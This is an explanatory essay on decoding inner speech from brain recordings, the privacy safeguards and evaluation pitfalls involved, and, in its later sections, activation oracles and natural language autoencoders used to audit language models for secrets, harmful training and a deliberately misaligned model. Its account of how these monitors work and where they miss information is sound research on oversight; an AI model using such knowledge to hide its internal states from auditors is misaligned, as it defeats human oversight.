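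*Feasibility of decoding covert speech in ECoG with a Transformer*, an earlier paper, used brain recordings from 16 people with electrodes implanted for epilepsy treatment, who said eight Japanese sentences aloud or silently. On the silent sentences, a decoder trained on speech aloud did about as well as one trained on silent speech, getting 46.3% of the tokens wrong compared with 46.6%. The paper presents this as an advantage, because speech aloud is much easier to collect. It also raises a privacy concern, because people who provide recordings only of speech aloud may also be providing what a decoder needs to read their silent speech.

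### Speech that nobody asked for

Imagining a sentence on cue may not be much like talking to oneself, so Kunz and colleagues designed tasks meant to elicit inner speech without instructing people to use it.

In one task, T12 saw three arrows, such as up, right, up, and had to remember them for a moment before moving a joystick in those directions. Many people would remember them by silently repeating "up, right, up". The researchers trained classifiers on her brain activity from the waiting period to distinguish sequences that differed in only one position. The classifiers did better than chance for all three positions.

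The signal might have come from planning the hand movements, so the study included two control tasks. One showed a single arrow, which is easy to remember without words. In the other, T12 saw three connected line segments and had to draw them, which people can do from a mental picture. Both involved similar hand movements, but the classifiers could not identify the directions in either.

T12 then repeated the arrow task with instructions to remember the arrows either as words or as a picture. She made no mistakes with either strategy, but the classifiers were more accurate when she used words. Classifiers trained on her attempts to say the directions aloud also did better than chance when she memorised the arrows as words, which is good evidence that the signal was inner speech. The effect was weaker in T16, appearing only for the first arrow and only after the cue to start moving.

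The picture strategy suggests that a person can keep these electrodes from picking up some information by not putting it into words. But T12 was following instructions, and unlike the volunteers in the Texas resistance test, she wasn't trying to defeat the decoder.

The counting task came closer to reading out words. T15 and T16 looked at a 10-by-10 grid of coloured shapes and counted the 10 to 20 that had a given shape and colour. The decoder had been trained on inner speech produced on cue. An ordinary language model would have spoiled the test, because it predicts "three" after "one, two" whatever the brain is doing. The researchers therefore used one that could produce only the numbers from one to twenty, each independently of its neighbours.

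The decoded numbers rose as the count went on, with a slope of 0.48 for T15 and 0.33 for T16. The slope would have been 1 if the decoder had caught every number exactly once, because each number would have been one higher than the last. Recordings of imagined sentences, joined together to last as long as the counting trials, showed no such rise.

With the ordinary large-vocabulary language model, the decoder produced an average of 0.45 number words per trial for T15 and 2.0 for T16, compared with 0 and 0.09 for imagined sentences. The participants had to count to at least ten, so the output would have shown very little of the count.

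In the last and most open-ended test, T15 and T16 responded silently to prompts that called for words, such as a favourite film quote, or for memories, such as their morning routine. Sometimes the prompt was to clear their minds. The researchers counted the words the decoder produced.

| Prompt | Words per trial, T15 | Words per trial, T16 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal thought | 22.3 | 9.3 |
| Autobiographical thought | 6.7 | 7.2 |
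| "Clear your mind" | 5.8 | 4.6 |

The decoder produced significantly more words when participants were given verbal prompts than when they tried to clear their minds, so it was probably responding to inner speech. But a word count can't be used to determine what they were saying to themselves. The decoded text was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues chose not to publish it, partly to protect the participants' privacy and partly because they couldn't tell whether it matched what the participants had thought. The decoder still produced about five words when people tried to think of nothing, perhaps because their minds wandered or because it produces a few words from activity unrelated to speech.

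Implanted electrodes have been used to decode sentences that people imagine on cue. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) states that results from implants settle whether inner speech can be decoded, but for private thought the evidence covers only fragments such as directions and numbers. Nobody in the 2025 experiments recovered a complete, intelligible sentence from free thinking. Kunz and colleagues suggest that decoding may only ever work for thoughts that people put into definite words, such as song lyrics or a count.

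### The difference between trying and imagining

If imagining a word produces just a weaker version of the neural activity from attempting to say it, a decoder might struggle to tell the two apart. The first experiment could not show whether they were distinguishable, because each block of trials contained only one kind of speech. Firing rates drift over time, which could have caused any difference in average activity between blocks. The researchers therefore ran another experiment that mixed attempted and imagined words at random within each block.

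This time there was a clear difference in average activity. If $c_a$ is the average over all attempted words and $c_i$ the average over all imagined words, the direction from one to the other is

$$v = \frac{c_a - c_i}{\lVert c_a - c_i \rVert}.$$

Kunz and colleagues call this the motor-intent dimension. The gap between trying to say a word and imagining the same word was about as large as the gap between two different words, and in T15 it was larger. The researchers then removed this direction from each recording $x$ by computing $x - (x \cdot v)\,v$. Classifiers could still identify the word about as well as before, but more often confused attempted words with imagined ones.

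The separation also appeared in T17, whose attempts to speak produce no visible movement, so it does not depend on the mouth moving. But the direction could partly reflect effort, so calling it "intent" goes slightly beyond the evidence.

An invented example shows why a decoder might ignore such a useful signal. Suppose a recording has only three numbers, of which two depend on the word and the last depends on whether the person is trying to speak:

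| What the person does | Recording |
|---|---|
| Tries to say "pen" | (2, 0, 3) |
| Tries to say "book" | (0, 2, 3) |
| Rests | (0, 0, 0) |
| Imagines saying "pen" | (1, 0, 0) |

A decoder trained on attempted speech and rest learns from only the top three rows. It could learn to stay silent whenever the last number is low, or whenever the word pattern is weak, since either rule fits those rows perfectly. If it learns to rely on the word pattern, it may decode the imagined "pen" as attempted speech. Adding the bottom row to the training data, with silence as the correct output, pushes the decoder towards using the last number.

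### Training for silence

The researchers tried this remedy on real recordings by training decoders on attempted sentences with their usual phoneme labels and on imagined sentences labelled as silence. These decoders performed about as well as ordinary ones on attempted speech, but they largely stopped producing output for imagined sentences. The test was offline and used sentences that participants had imagined on cue, so it doesn't show whether the decoder would also ignore a stray thought.

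*Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex* (Silva, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar safeguard in live use with two people who were paralysed by strokes and had electrodes on the surface of the brain. The system had a ten-word vocabulary. Its speech detector was trained on examples of attempted speech, listening and, for one participant, reading. Another network checked each apparent attempt to speak before the system decoded it.

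In 63 minutes of reading and listening, neither activity triggered the system, though a laugh did once. When the researchers reanalysed the recordings without these measures, false activations occurred as often as every 27 seconds for one participant and every three minutes for the other.

One participant also spent six minutes silently recalling memories, such as his happiest from childhood, without setting off the system. This is only limited evidence that the system doesn't pick up inner speech, because recalling a memory may not involve much of it. In the 2025 inner-speech experiments, T15's decoder produced hardly more words for autobiographical prompts than when he cleared his mind.

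Ordinary decoders can also mistake speech that a patient hears for the patient's own. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don't put words in my mouth*, trained decoders on syllables that five epilepsy patients had spoken, then tested them while the patients listened to someone else. The decoders classified an average of 37% of the heard syllables as the patient's own speech (range 4% to 93%). Differences between recording sessions explain some of this, since the decoders also misread 23% of the pauses. Correcting for those differences lowered the rates to 21% for heard syllables and 7.5% for pauses. A classifier trained on examples of speaking, listening and rest could tell the three apart about 92% of the time, compared with about 68% by chance.

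So the decoder needs examples of what to ignore, which means collecting some extra data. A careful check could also slow future systems by one or two seconds. When Silva and colleagues asked their participants about trading speed for fewer false activations, one wanted the stricter system in every situation. The other wanted it for formal occasions such as a work presentation, but preferred a faster system with some false activations for casual conversation.

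Some decoders may also need less protection. Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that T15's earlier decoder was already highly specific to attempted speech without special training.

### A mental password

Training a decoder to treat inner speech as silence can't protect someone who wants to communicate by inner speech, because the decoder would ignore the sentences they want to share too. Kunz and colleagues instead tested a keyword. The system gave no output unless the participant T12 first silently said "chittychittybangbang", which they chose because it is long, distinctive and unlikely to come up by accident.

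T12 imagined 40 sentences, once with the keyword and once without. The system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials. It decoded the sentences themselves far less reliably, with a word error rate of 43% on a 50-word vocabulary.

The result is promising, but it comes from one session with one person, and the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 93%. The test also used the keyword in half of the trials. In daily life, a user might silently think thousands of sentences for every one they want the system to output, so even a very low rate of false unlocking would expose some of them.

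### Does decoding require cooperation?

Boccato and colleagues write that successful decoding "requires user cooperation". The defences they suggest, silent counting and talking to oneself, now look odd because decoders picked up traces of both in the 2025 experiments. These defences may still garble a sentence the user is trying to say at the same time, but they could also give the decoder something else to pick up.

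Building a decoder requires the person's cooperation, because it takes surgery and training sentences. But once the decoder exists, it can pick up things the person never offered.

The evidence for such a leak is still incomplete. The decoders trained only on attempted speech read sentences that people imagined on cue, while the one that picked up silent counting had been trained on imagined speech. Sankaran and Chiong raise the possibility that decoders trained on communicative signals might fail on private ones, which would be a natural safeguard. They are referring to brain areas between motor cortex and the areas for meaning, where nobody yet knows whether this is true. In motor cortex, the inner-speech results suggest that this safeguard is unreliable.

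By analogy, an activation reader trained on information that a model includes in its output might also detect information that the model represents but leaves out. This would help people who check models for safety.

Much of the protection for a person with an implant therefore depends on whoever trains and runs the decoder. The user can't tell from the outside whether the training data included inner speech labelled as silence. The keyword has a similar weakness. The software decodes everything to detect the keyword, then suppresses the output if the keyword is missing, and anyone who controls the software could remove the suppression. *Promises but Also Perils*, a commentary on Sankaran and Chiong's article, makes the broader point that a capacity developed to restore speech can later serve other purposes.

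Stored recordings are a further risk, because they still contain inner speech even if the decoder is trained to ignore it. Someone who obtained them could train a different decoder without the silence labels. It is therefore important to limit what a device stores, as Khajehnejad and colleagues recommend. They would also let users consent separately to the use of attempted and inner speech, and change their minds later.

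## When the words come from the decoder and not from the brain

A decoder can score far above chance without getting anything useful from the recording. Suvakovic and colleagues found this in July 2026 with a decoder of their own, separate from their rebuilt Texas pipeline. This decoder feeds a person's fMRI scans into Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. They froze the language model's layers and trained new ones to pass the scans into it. For each two-second scan, the decoder predicts one word from the scan and a few of the preceding words.

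In one test, the decoder ranked the correct next word first among 100 candidates 42.86% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. When the researchers set every scan to zero, accuracy stayed at about 43%. When they removed the preceding words instead, it fell to roughly zero, so the preceding words accounted for nearly all of the score.

The researchers had tried to prevent this by hiding half of the preceding words during training. It didn't work, probably because the remaining words still predicted the next word much better than a noisy scan could.

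They suggest that the scans influenced the output and made it slightly worse, but the two accuracies are too close to support that. The decoder had the right word in its top ten 54.29% of the time, and both percentages match whole numbers out of 35 (15 and 19). If the test was that small, it could also have missed a modest benefit from the scans.

### Noise in place of EEG

*Brain-to-text*, a 2015 paper on implanted electrodes, checked for this problem by measuring how well its language model and dictionary did without any neural information. Many later papers on turning EEG into text left out such a baseline.

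In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) took a well-known 2022 design and trained it either on EEG from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles or on random numbers. They also examined teacher forcing, in which the test software replaces each word the decoder predicts with the true word before the decoder predicts the next one. This is a normal way to train a language model, but a patient's device would never have the true words.

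With teacher forcing, the original version of the decoder got a BLEU-1 score of 39.3% on EEG and 39.7% on noise. Without it, the scores were 13.7% and 14.2%. Teacher forcing therefore made the output look much better, but EEG scored no higher than noise in either case. When the true text was a reviewer's remark that a film was neither particularly good nor monstrous, the decoder without teacher forcing produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." With teacher forcing, it produced a garbled sentence about a movie, the same one for EEG and noise.

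One of the three language models they tried did score about a point higher on EEG than on noise. But a journal version, *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (2025), again found that many models did at least as well on noise as on EEG. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) reports that the team then recommended that researchers always report a noise baseline, stop using teacher forcing in tests and give confidence intervals.

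Researchers still disagree about whether the fault lies with EEG or with the data. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, tested eight models on the same reading data and found no reliable difference between their results with EEG and with noise. They blame the dataset, in which people don't reread the same sentences across sessions. They also recorded two people who silently recalled the same sentences up to 16 times over several days, then measured how well a network's summary of the EEG correlated with a numerical summary of the sentence. The best model reached 17.1% with EEG and 6.5% with noise.

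This is a real difference, but the test sentences had also appeared in training. The experiment shows that EEG can help recognise a familiar sentence, which is much easier than writing out a new one. When the researchers scored generated text instead, EEG and noise again gave nearly the same results.

*Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) avoids free generation by decoding a few keywords from EEG and using them to recover a sentence. It compares the decoded keywords with random ones and the true ones, and concludes that the EEG contributes information about the particular sentence. However, it only has to find the sentence in a fixed pool.

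### Recalling a story from the training data

A decoder can also reproduce test text because it has already seen it. This happens easily because laboratories play the same stories to many people. One public fMRI collection has recordings from 345 people but uses only 27 stories.

Suppose a team trains a decoder on 300 of these people and tests it on the other 45, using the same stories. During training, the decoder gets many different people's scans for the same passage. Since only the scans vary, the easiest thing to learn is the words. In the test, the decoder needs only a hint of which passage it is, such as a few opening words, and can then produce the rest from memory.

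Yin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding*, measured the effect in a paper that appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2025. They trained an existing fMRI decoder called UniCoRN on different divisions of the data, then tested it with the scans in the right order, with shuffled scans, and on an extra set of new people hearing new stories. These are its BLEU-1 scores:

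| Original test set | Correct scans | Shuffled scans | Extra test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar stories | 49.6% | 47.4% | 18.4% |
| Familiar people, new stories | 26.4% | 20.2% | 23.3% |
| New people, new stories | 22.8% | 18.2% | 21.6% |

The decoder scored twice as high on familiar stories as it did with new people and new stories, but shuffling the scans barely changed that higher score. With new people and new stories, shuffling lowered the score by 4.6 points. The lower score is better evidence of decoding because more of it depends on the scans.

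It is odd that a decoder given shuffled scans could recall the right passage. Either the test also supplied the true preceding words, or the shuffled scans still contained some information about the passage.

Testing a decoder on people whose recordings were used to train it is a problem only if the team claims that it works on new people. The Texas team claimed only that each decoder worked for the person who had supplied its training data, so it could test the decoder on that same person. A team that claims its decoder works on anyone must keep all of the test participants' recordings out of training, because the network could otherwise adapt to their individual patterns.

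Random splits within a single recording are even worse. Each fMRI sample in these experiments spans about ten consecutive scans, so neighbouring samples share most of their text. Adeika and Osuagwu describe a similar problem with EEG, where a classifier can learn to recognise which recording a segment came from instead of what the person was imagining.

A clean split sacrifices a lot of data, because researchers have to discard every recording in which a training participant heard a test story. Yin and colleagues suggest recruiting new people for the test and playing them stories that nobody else in the study has heard.

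### Clues in the length and timing of a recording

Even with a clean split between training and test data, the length of a recording can help a decoder identify the words. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, replaced MEG recordings of people listening to stories with random noise of the same length. A decoder still ranked the correct next token first 66.3% of the time, because sentences differ in length and this helped identify them. Once every input had the same length, accuracy fell to 1.5% for noise and 5.1% for real MEG.

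A subtler clue affected the word decoder that d’Ascoli and colleagues tested on 723 people. Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, noticed that it cuts a three-second window from the recording at the start of each word, then processes all the windows in a sentence together. Most words last well under three seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap. If the next word starts $d$ samples later, then

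$$x_i(t+d) = x_{i+1}(t)$$

wherever windows $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$ overlap. A network can find $d$ by sliding one window along the other until they match. That tells it roughly how long the word lasted, and "the" is usually much shorter than "yesterday".

They tested this with a synthetic signal that had no connection to any brain but overlapped in the same way. The task was to pick the correct word from the 50 most common, where guessing would be right 2% of the time.

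| Input | Timing clue present | Timing clue removed |
|---|---|---|
| Real MEG | 22.3% | 9.5% |
| Synthetic signal | 22.0% | 5.8% |

The main results come from one person with about 80 hours of recordings, but the effect also appeared in 32 others. I infer that this effect weakens the earlier evidence from this decoder that other people's data helps, because more recordings also give a network more chances to learn how long words last. Two of the nine datasets in the original study avoid this problem because every word in them lasted the same amount of time.

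Testing the decoder on blank input would not have revealed this fault. A row of zeros is the same wherever the windows start, so it removes the timing clue along with the brain data. Accuracy would drop, and the decoder would seem to have passed the test.

Sometimes the decoder does use brain activity, but it uses the response to a cue instead of the thought it is meant to decode. Rybář, Poli and Daly (2024), in *Using data from cue presentations results in grossly overestimating semantic BCI performance*, showed people a picture of an animal or a tool, then asked them to imagine it or silently name it. Classifiers could tell animals from tools with up to 71.3% accuracy from EEG recorded while the picture was on the screen. They did no better than chance on EEG from the mental tasks that followed. Nearly all the earlier EEG studies that the paper lists had included data from the picture or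 spoken cue in their analysis, so they may have decoded what people perceived rather than what they thought.

### Choosing a baseline

Jayalath and Parker Jones also built a decoder that handles each word separately and combines the results with a language model. They tested it on short sentences that a patient might need, with a 92-word vocabulary, known word timings and five recordings of each word. The results show how much the choice of baseline matters:

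| What the language model received | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Correct brain recordings | 36.6% |
| Nothing | 73.8% |
| Shuffled brain predictions | 88.3% |
| Noise | 97.1% |

Noise did much worse than nothing because it pushed the language model towards wrong words. A decoder could therefore beat noise easily and still be worse than having no decoder. This was true of the original version that processes windows together. Combined with the same language model, it had an error rate of 79.4%, which looks respectable next to 97.1% but is worse than 73.8%. (The test sentences combined separate recordings, so the timing clue was not available to it.)

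Testing a decoder on blank input or noise is most informative when the score doesn't fall. A fall is harder to interpret, because unfamiliar input can break a network. Shuffling is better in this respect because it uses real brain data from the wrong moment. A decoder that responds only to general features of brain data should then score the same. But if the shuffled recordings also have the wrong length or timing, the score may fall for that reason alone.

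For decoders that search through candidate texts, the best chance level comes from running the same search without the brain. Guo and colleagues replaced each candidate's match to the scan with a random number and left everything else unchanged. They did this 200 times for each test text. *Beyond Parallel Tracking* (2026) uses the same type of baseline. If $\mu$ is the average score of the brain-free texts and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a decoder with score $s$ gets

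$$z = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

This removes any credit for fluent English in the right style. But as with Tang and Huth's scores, a high value doesn't mean the text is good. In an invented example, brain-free texts average 0.800 with a standard deviation of 0.002, and the decoder scores 0.810. Its $z$ is 5, so the scan almost certainly mattered, but a reader might not notice any improvement.

### Why similarity scores reward generic text

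Many papers report BERTScore, the measure of meaning that Tang and Huth used. It relies on a language model to turn each word or word fragment into a vector. For each vector $x_i$ in the true text, it finds the closest vector $y_j$ in the decoded text and averages the similarities:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos(x_i, y_j).$$

It then does the same in the other direction and combines the two averages. Every word gets a best match, however poor, and the vectors for unrelated English words tend to be fairly similar, so in practice the lowest scores are far above zero.

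Zhang, Liu and colleagues scored a few fixed phrases as if a decoder had produced them for every sentence. "I don't know" got a BERTScore of 0.80, and "the the" got 0.87, although both had word error rates above 95%. The second score is higher than the one reported for an actual MEG decoder, about 0.84. The Llama decoder scored 0.888 but got only 22 of 214 words right, and its most common outputs were function words such as "and".

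*The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026) points out that no text score can show on its own whether a sentence came from the brain or from the language model. BERTScore can still be useful if we subtract the score of text generated without brain data.

### A procedure for checking a reader

These steps should also suit activation readers, with activations in place of brain recordings, although that is an inference by analogy.

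1. Let the reader generate its whole output without seeing any of the true text. This catches scores that come from the correct preceding words.
2. Search the training data for the test text, including recordings from other subjects. This catches recall of familiar passages.
3. If the claim covers new subjects, keep everything from the test subjects out of training. This catches a reader that has adapted to particular individuals.
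4. Test only on data from the period or process that the claim is about. This catches a reader that detects the prompt instead of the thought.
5. Blank the input. If the score holds up, the reader doesn't need the recording.
6. Swap in recordings from other test items with the same length and timing. This catches a reader whose output would be much the same for any recording.
7. Replace the recording with a synthetic signal that keeps its length, timing and overlaps, and train the reader again. This catches clues in how the researchers cut up the data.
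8. Generate a few hundred texts with the same software and no recording, and report how far the reader's score is above theirs. This catches credit that belongs to the language prior.
9. Score a few stock phrases, such as "I don't know", with the same metric. If they do nearly as well as the reader, the metric is rewarding generic text.

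## Tools that describe a model's activations in words, and how far they carry over

The most flexible activation readers are language models. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes it without a question. Both usually start as copies of the model they read. Brain decoding has no equivalent, because nobody can copy a volunteer's brain and train the copy to describe the original's scans. Starting with the same internal representations as the subject model could be a large advantage, but a reader might lose it as soon as the subject model changes.

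### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to accept activations as part of a prompt. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents a film review as positive. The software runs the review through the model and saves the activations of, say, three tokens at layer 18. It then gives the oracle a prompt with the layer number, three question marks as placeholders, and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle never receives the review. Instead, the software adds the saved activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders, near the start of the network:

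$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's activation at placeholder $i$, and $v_i$ is the saved one. The formula rescales each $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$, so saved activations from any layer have a suitable size. An earlier method overwrote the oracle's activations instead of adding to them. When the team tried overwriting at the same layer, activations grew 100,000-fold during training.

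For the open models, the team kept the copied model fixed and trained a small set of added weights, using about a million examples:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The words just before or after the saved activations |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no to questions such as whether a review is negative |
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | Facts about the background instructions in a conversation, such as the tone they ask for |

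Context prediction needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. With the total held at 400,000 examples, training on all three tasks beat training without context prediction on most tests. Training on the full set of one million examples did better still. Training took about 10 hours on one high-end chip for Qwen3-8B and 90 chip-hours for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

The hardest tests concern information in the subject model's weights but not in the text it processes. In one test, the team fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, with facts such as each person's favourite food. They then gave a model only "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle about that person. For open models, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

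These scores are low, but the models being read were themselves inconsistent. After fine-tuning, they answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, yet did little better than guessing on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on those yes-or-no questions than the models they were reading. On four auditing tests involving secrets or harmful training, oracles matched or beat earlier methods that use a model's internals, and on three they were the best method of any kind.

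### Natural language autoencoders

It is hard to write training answers to questions about activations, because nobody knows everything an activation encodes. NLAs avoid this problem by using the activation itself as the training target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced a design in which one copy of the subject model (the describer) turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and another copy (the rebuilder) turns those paragraphs back into an activation. If the result is close to the original, the paragraphs must have carried much of the information needed to rebuild it.

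The describer receives the activation in place of a token in a fixed prompt. The rebuilder keeps only the subject's layers up to the one of interest, followed by a linear step that outputs the activation. Training has three stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises text snippets that stop at random points, listing the features a model would probably use to predict what comes next.
2. The describer learns to produce these summaries from the activations at the stopping points, and the rebuilder learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
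3. Reinforcement learning takes over. The describer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that lead to a smaller rebuilding error more likely. The rebuilder keeps learning from the same descriptions.

Write $h$ for an activation, $z$ for a description, $D$ for the describer and $R$ for the rebuilder. The final stage minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(h)} \big[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\big],$$

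the average squared error over activations and over the descriptions that $D$ produces for them.

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable, and some early runs without the summaries degenerated into garbled text even as rebuilding improved. The summaries give the describer a readable style to start with, and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions, or translating them into French, made rebuilding only slightly worse, so the useful information seems to be in their ordinary meaning and not in a hidden code.

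NLAs take much more compute than oracles. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, or about 580 chip-hours. Running an NLA is also slow, because it writes around 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

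### What variance explained measures

The usual score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A rebuilder that outputs the average every time scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Training on the summaries alone typically gives 0.3 to 0.4. After reinforcement learning, the NLAs in Anthropic's paper reach 0.6 to 0.8. The Gemma run went from 0.38 to 0.71. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes longer than the last.

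The denominator matters because activations from unrelated texts are already fairly similar. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) reports that a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B rebuilds activations with a cosine similarity of 0.866 to the original, compared with 0.328 for an activation from some other text. For vectors of length 1, the squared error is $2(1 - 0.866) \approx 0.27$, and the variance is roughly $1 - 0.33 = 0.67$. This gives a rough FVE estimate of about 0.6, which is within Anthropic's range.

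A high FVE also doesn't show that a description goes beyond the text. The rebuilder is a copy of the subject's early layers, so if the description quotes the text, the rebuilder can recreate the activation by processing the same words. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing trained a rebuilder on only the last 12 tokens of the text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. The NLA they compared it with, which takes in activations from 12 positions, scored about 0.8.

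In practice, the standard NLA's descriptions shared an average of only 2.8 consecutive tokens with the text, so they were not mostly quoting it. But as training went on, the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model solved maths problems or when a book was written, even though the rebuilt activations kept getting more accurate.

### New text and new questions

A tool that reads activations may work on new text, new questions or a new subject, but success with one of these is weak evidence that it will work on the others.

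These tools seem to carry over most easily to new text. About 95% of the text used to train Anthropic's NLAs resembles ordinary pretraining data, yet the company uses them to audit conversations and coding sessions. The activation oracles also did well on seven classification datasets that they had not trained on, including one for identifying the language of a sentence. The team varied which token the activations came from during training, because always using the same position made the oracles brittle.

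These tools do worse on kinds of question they were not trained on. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, built a question-answering reader and trained one version only on classification and summary questions. On factual questions, such as a person's profession, it got a BERTScore of 0.143, compared with 0.361 for a version also trained on factual questions. (These BERTScores can be negative, so they are not comparable with the scores above 0.8 in brain decoding.) Both versions had the same initial training in extracting text from activations, so the first probably had access to the facts but had not learned to answer with them. Training on factual questions afterwards, without including the old questions, lowered the score on the old tasks from 0.314 to 0.195.

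Researchers can't ask NLAs questions, so the descriptions may leave out what they want to know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained some describers further to answer questions. These did better than a copy of the model with no earlier training in reading activations, but rewording a question could shift their scores by 10%. Other oracles in the same comparison had first been trained on millions of examples to reproduce earlier text. In one test, they tried to do that instead of answering the question.

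NLAs can also describe vectors that no text produced. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". They tested about 30,000 such analogies. At the best token position, the description named the expected word ("queen" in this case) 80 to 87% of the time, and almost never the subtracted word. The added word's association with the expected word doesn't explain most of this. In analogies where descriptions of the activation for "woman" or its equivalent never named the expected word, descriptions of the combined vector still did so 77 to 82% of the time. This is useful because researchers can subtract the activations of one version of a model from those of another and read a description of the difference.

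### Other layers of the same model

Changing the layer is a little like moving an electrode within the same brain. Each layer of a language model adds to the vector it receives, so nearby layers store information in similar ways. The activation oracles trained on activations from layers 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the subject model, and they also classified text well from layers at 33% and 66%. They did much worse at 0% and 10%, either because these layers contain less of the relevant information or because their activations were too unlike the training data. Results also varied among the training layers, with the 50% layer giving better results than the 75% layer on secret-keeping tests.

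How well an NLA works also depends on the layer it reads, and the layer it was trained on isn't always the best one. Bazzani and Mossing inserted concepts into Qwen3-8B at layer 12. Their NLA was trained only on layer 24, but its descriptions included the concepts more reliably when it read layers 12 and 18 than when it read layer 24. In Anthropic's audit of a deliberately misaligned model, NLA descriptions included the root of the problem when the NLA was trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint, but not when it was trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through.

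An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't choose the layer in advance. One remedy in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* is to give the describer activations from 28 layers while still rebuilding only layer 24. The resulting NLA was more sensitive to concepts from earlier layers and did about as well as the original or better on the other tests.

### Fine-tuned versions of the same model

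Developers often train a model further after its release, and building a new reader for every version would be expensive. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on original models and applied them unchanged to fine-tuned ones. The test with invented biographies therefore also checks whether an oracle works on models it was not trained on, much like testing a brain decoder on a new person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between fine-tuned versions of Claude, but say they did not study it carefully.

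Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran the released NLAs on fine-tuned versions of four open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and measured FVE. After light fine-tuning, the NLAs reconstructed activations noticeably less well only for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B.

This is encouraging, but a small drop in FVE doesn't show that an NLA has picked up what changed. Call the original activation $h$ and the fine-tuned one $h'$, and define the shift as the average of $\lVert h' - h \rVert^2$ divided by the denominator of the FVE. Suppose an NLA misses the change completely and rebuilds $h$ just as well as before. If its errors are unrelated to the change, then

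$$\text{FVE}_{\text{fine-tuned}} \approx \text{FVE}_{\text{original}} - \text{shift}.$$

In a hypothetical case where the original FVE is 0.70 and the shift is 0.03, an NLA that captures nothing new would still score 0.67. Light fine-tuning changes activations only a little, so we would expect a small loss whether or not the NLA captures what is new.

Tests that look for the new information itself are more convincing. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave the NLA the difference between the two versions' activations, its descriptions revealed most of the fine-tuned models' secret words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied unchanged NLAs to the fine-tuned models' activations themselves, and the descriptions stated the secret word at 14 to 27% of token positions.

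Each of these subject models was trained narrowly, on one behaviour or set of facts. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that realistic training changes a model in more ways. Electrode decoders often need a correction for each day's drift, but these readers worked on lightly fine-tuned models without one. It is still unclear how much more training a model could undergo before the readers stopped working.

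### Readers that did not start as copies

A different model can learn to read a subject model's activations almost as well as a copy of the subject can. Zhao and colleagues used adapters, small trained networks that convert the subject's activations into inputs for the reader. They compared several readers on the same Llama-3.1-8B activations, using questions about topics, facts and the gist of a text.

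| Reader of Llama-3.1-8B | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.388 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (a copy) | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.369 |
| Activation oracle (a copy) | 0.362 |
| Qwen3-4B, with only the adapter trained on Llama | 0.346 |
| Untrained copy | −0.147 |

The trained readers' scores differ much less from each other than from the untrained copy's, so training matters more than starting as a copy. The larger Qwen model read Llama's activations slightly better than Llama read its own. In the setup that scored 0.346, Qwen had already learned to answer questions about its own activations, and only the adapter was new.

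*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also found that using a describer built for a larger model can help. It describes features, which are directions in activation space that often correspond to a concept. With an adapter, a describer built for a 27-billion-parameter model did better on features from a 1-billion-parameter model than that model's own describer did, but it brought no improvement for a 4-billion-parameter model. However, Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which models explained their own computations better than a different model could.

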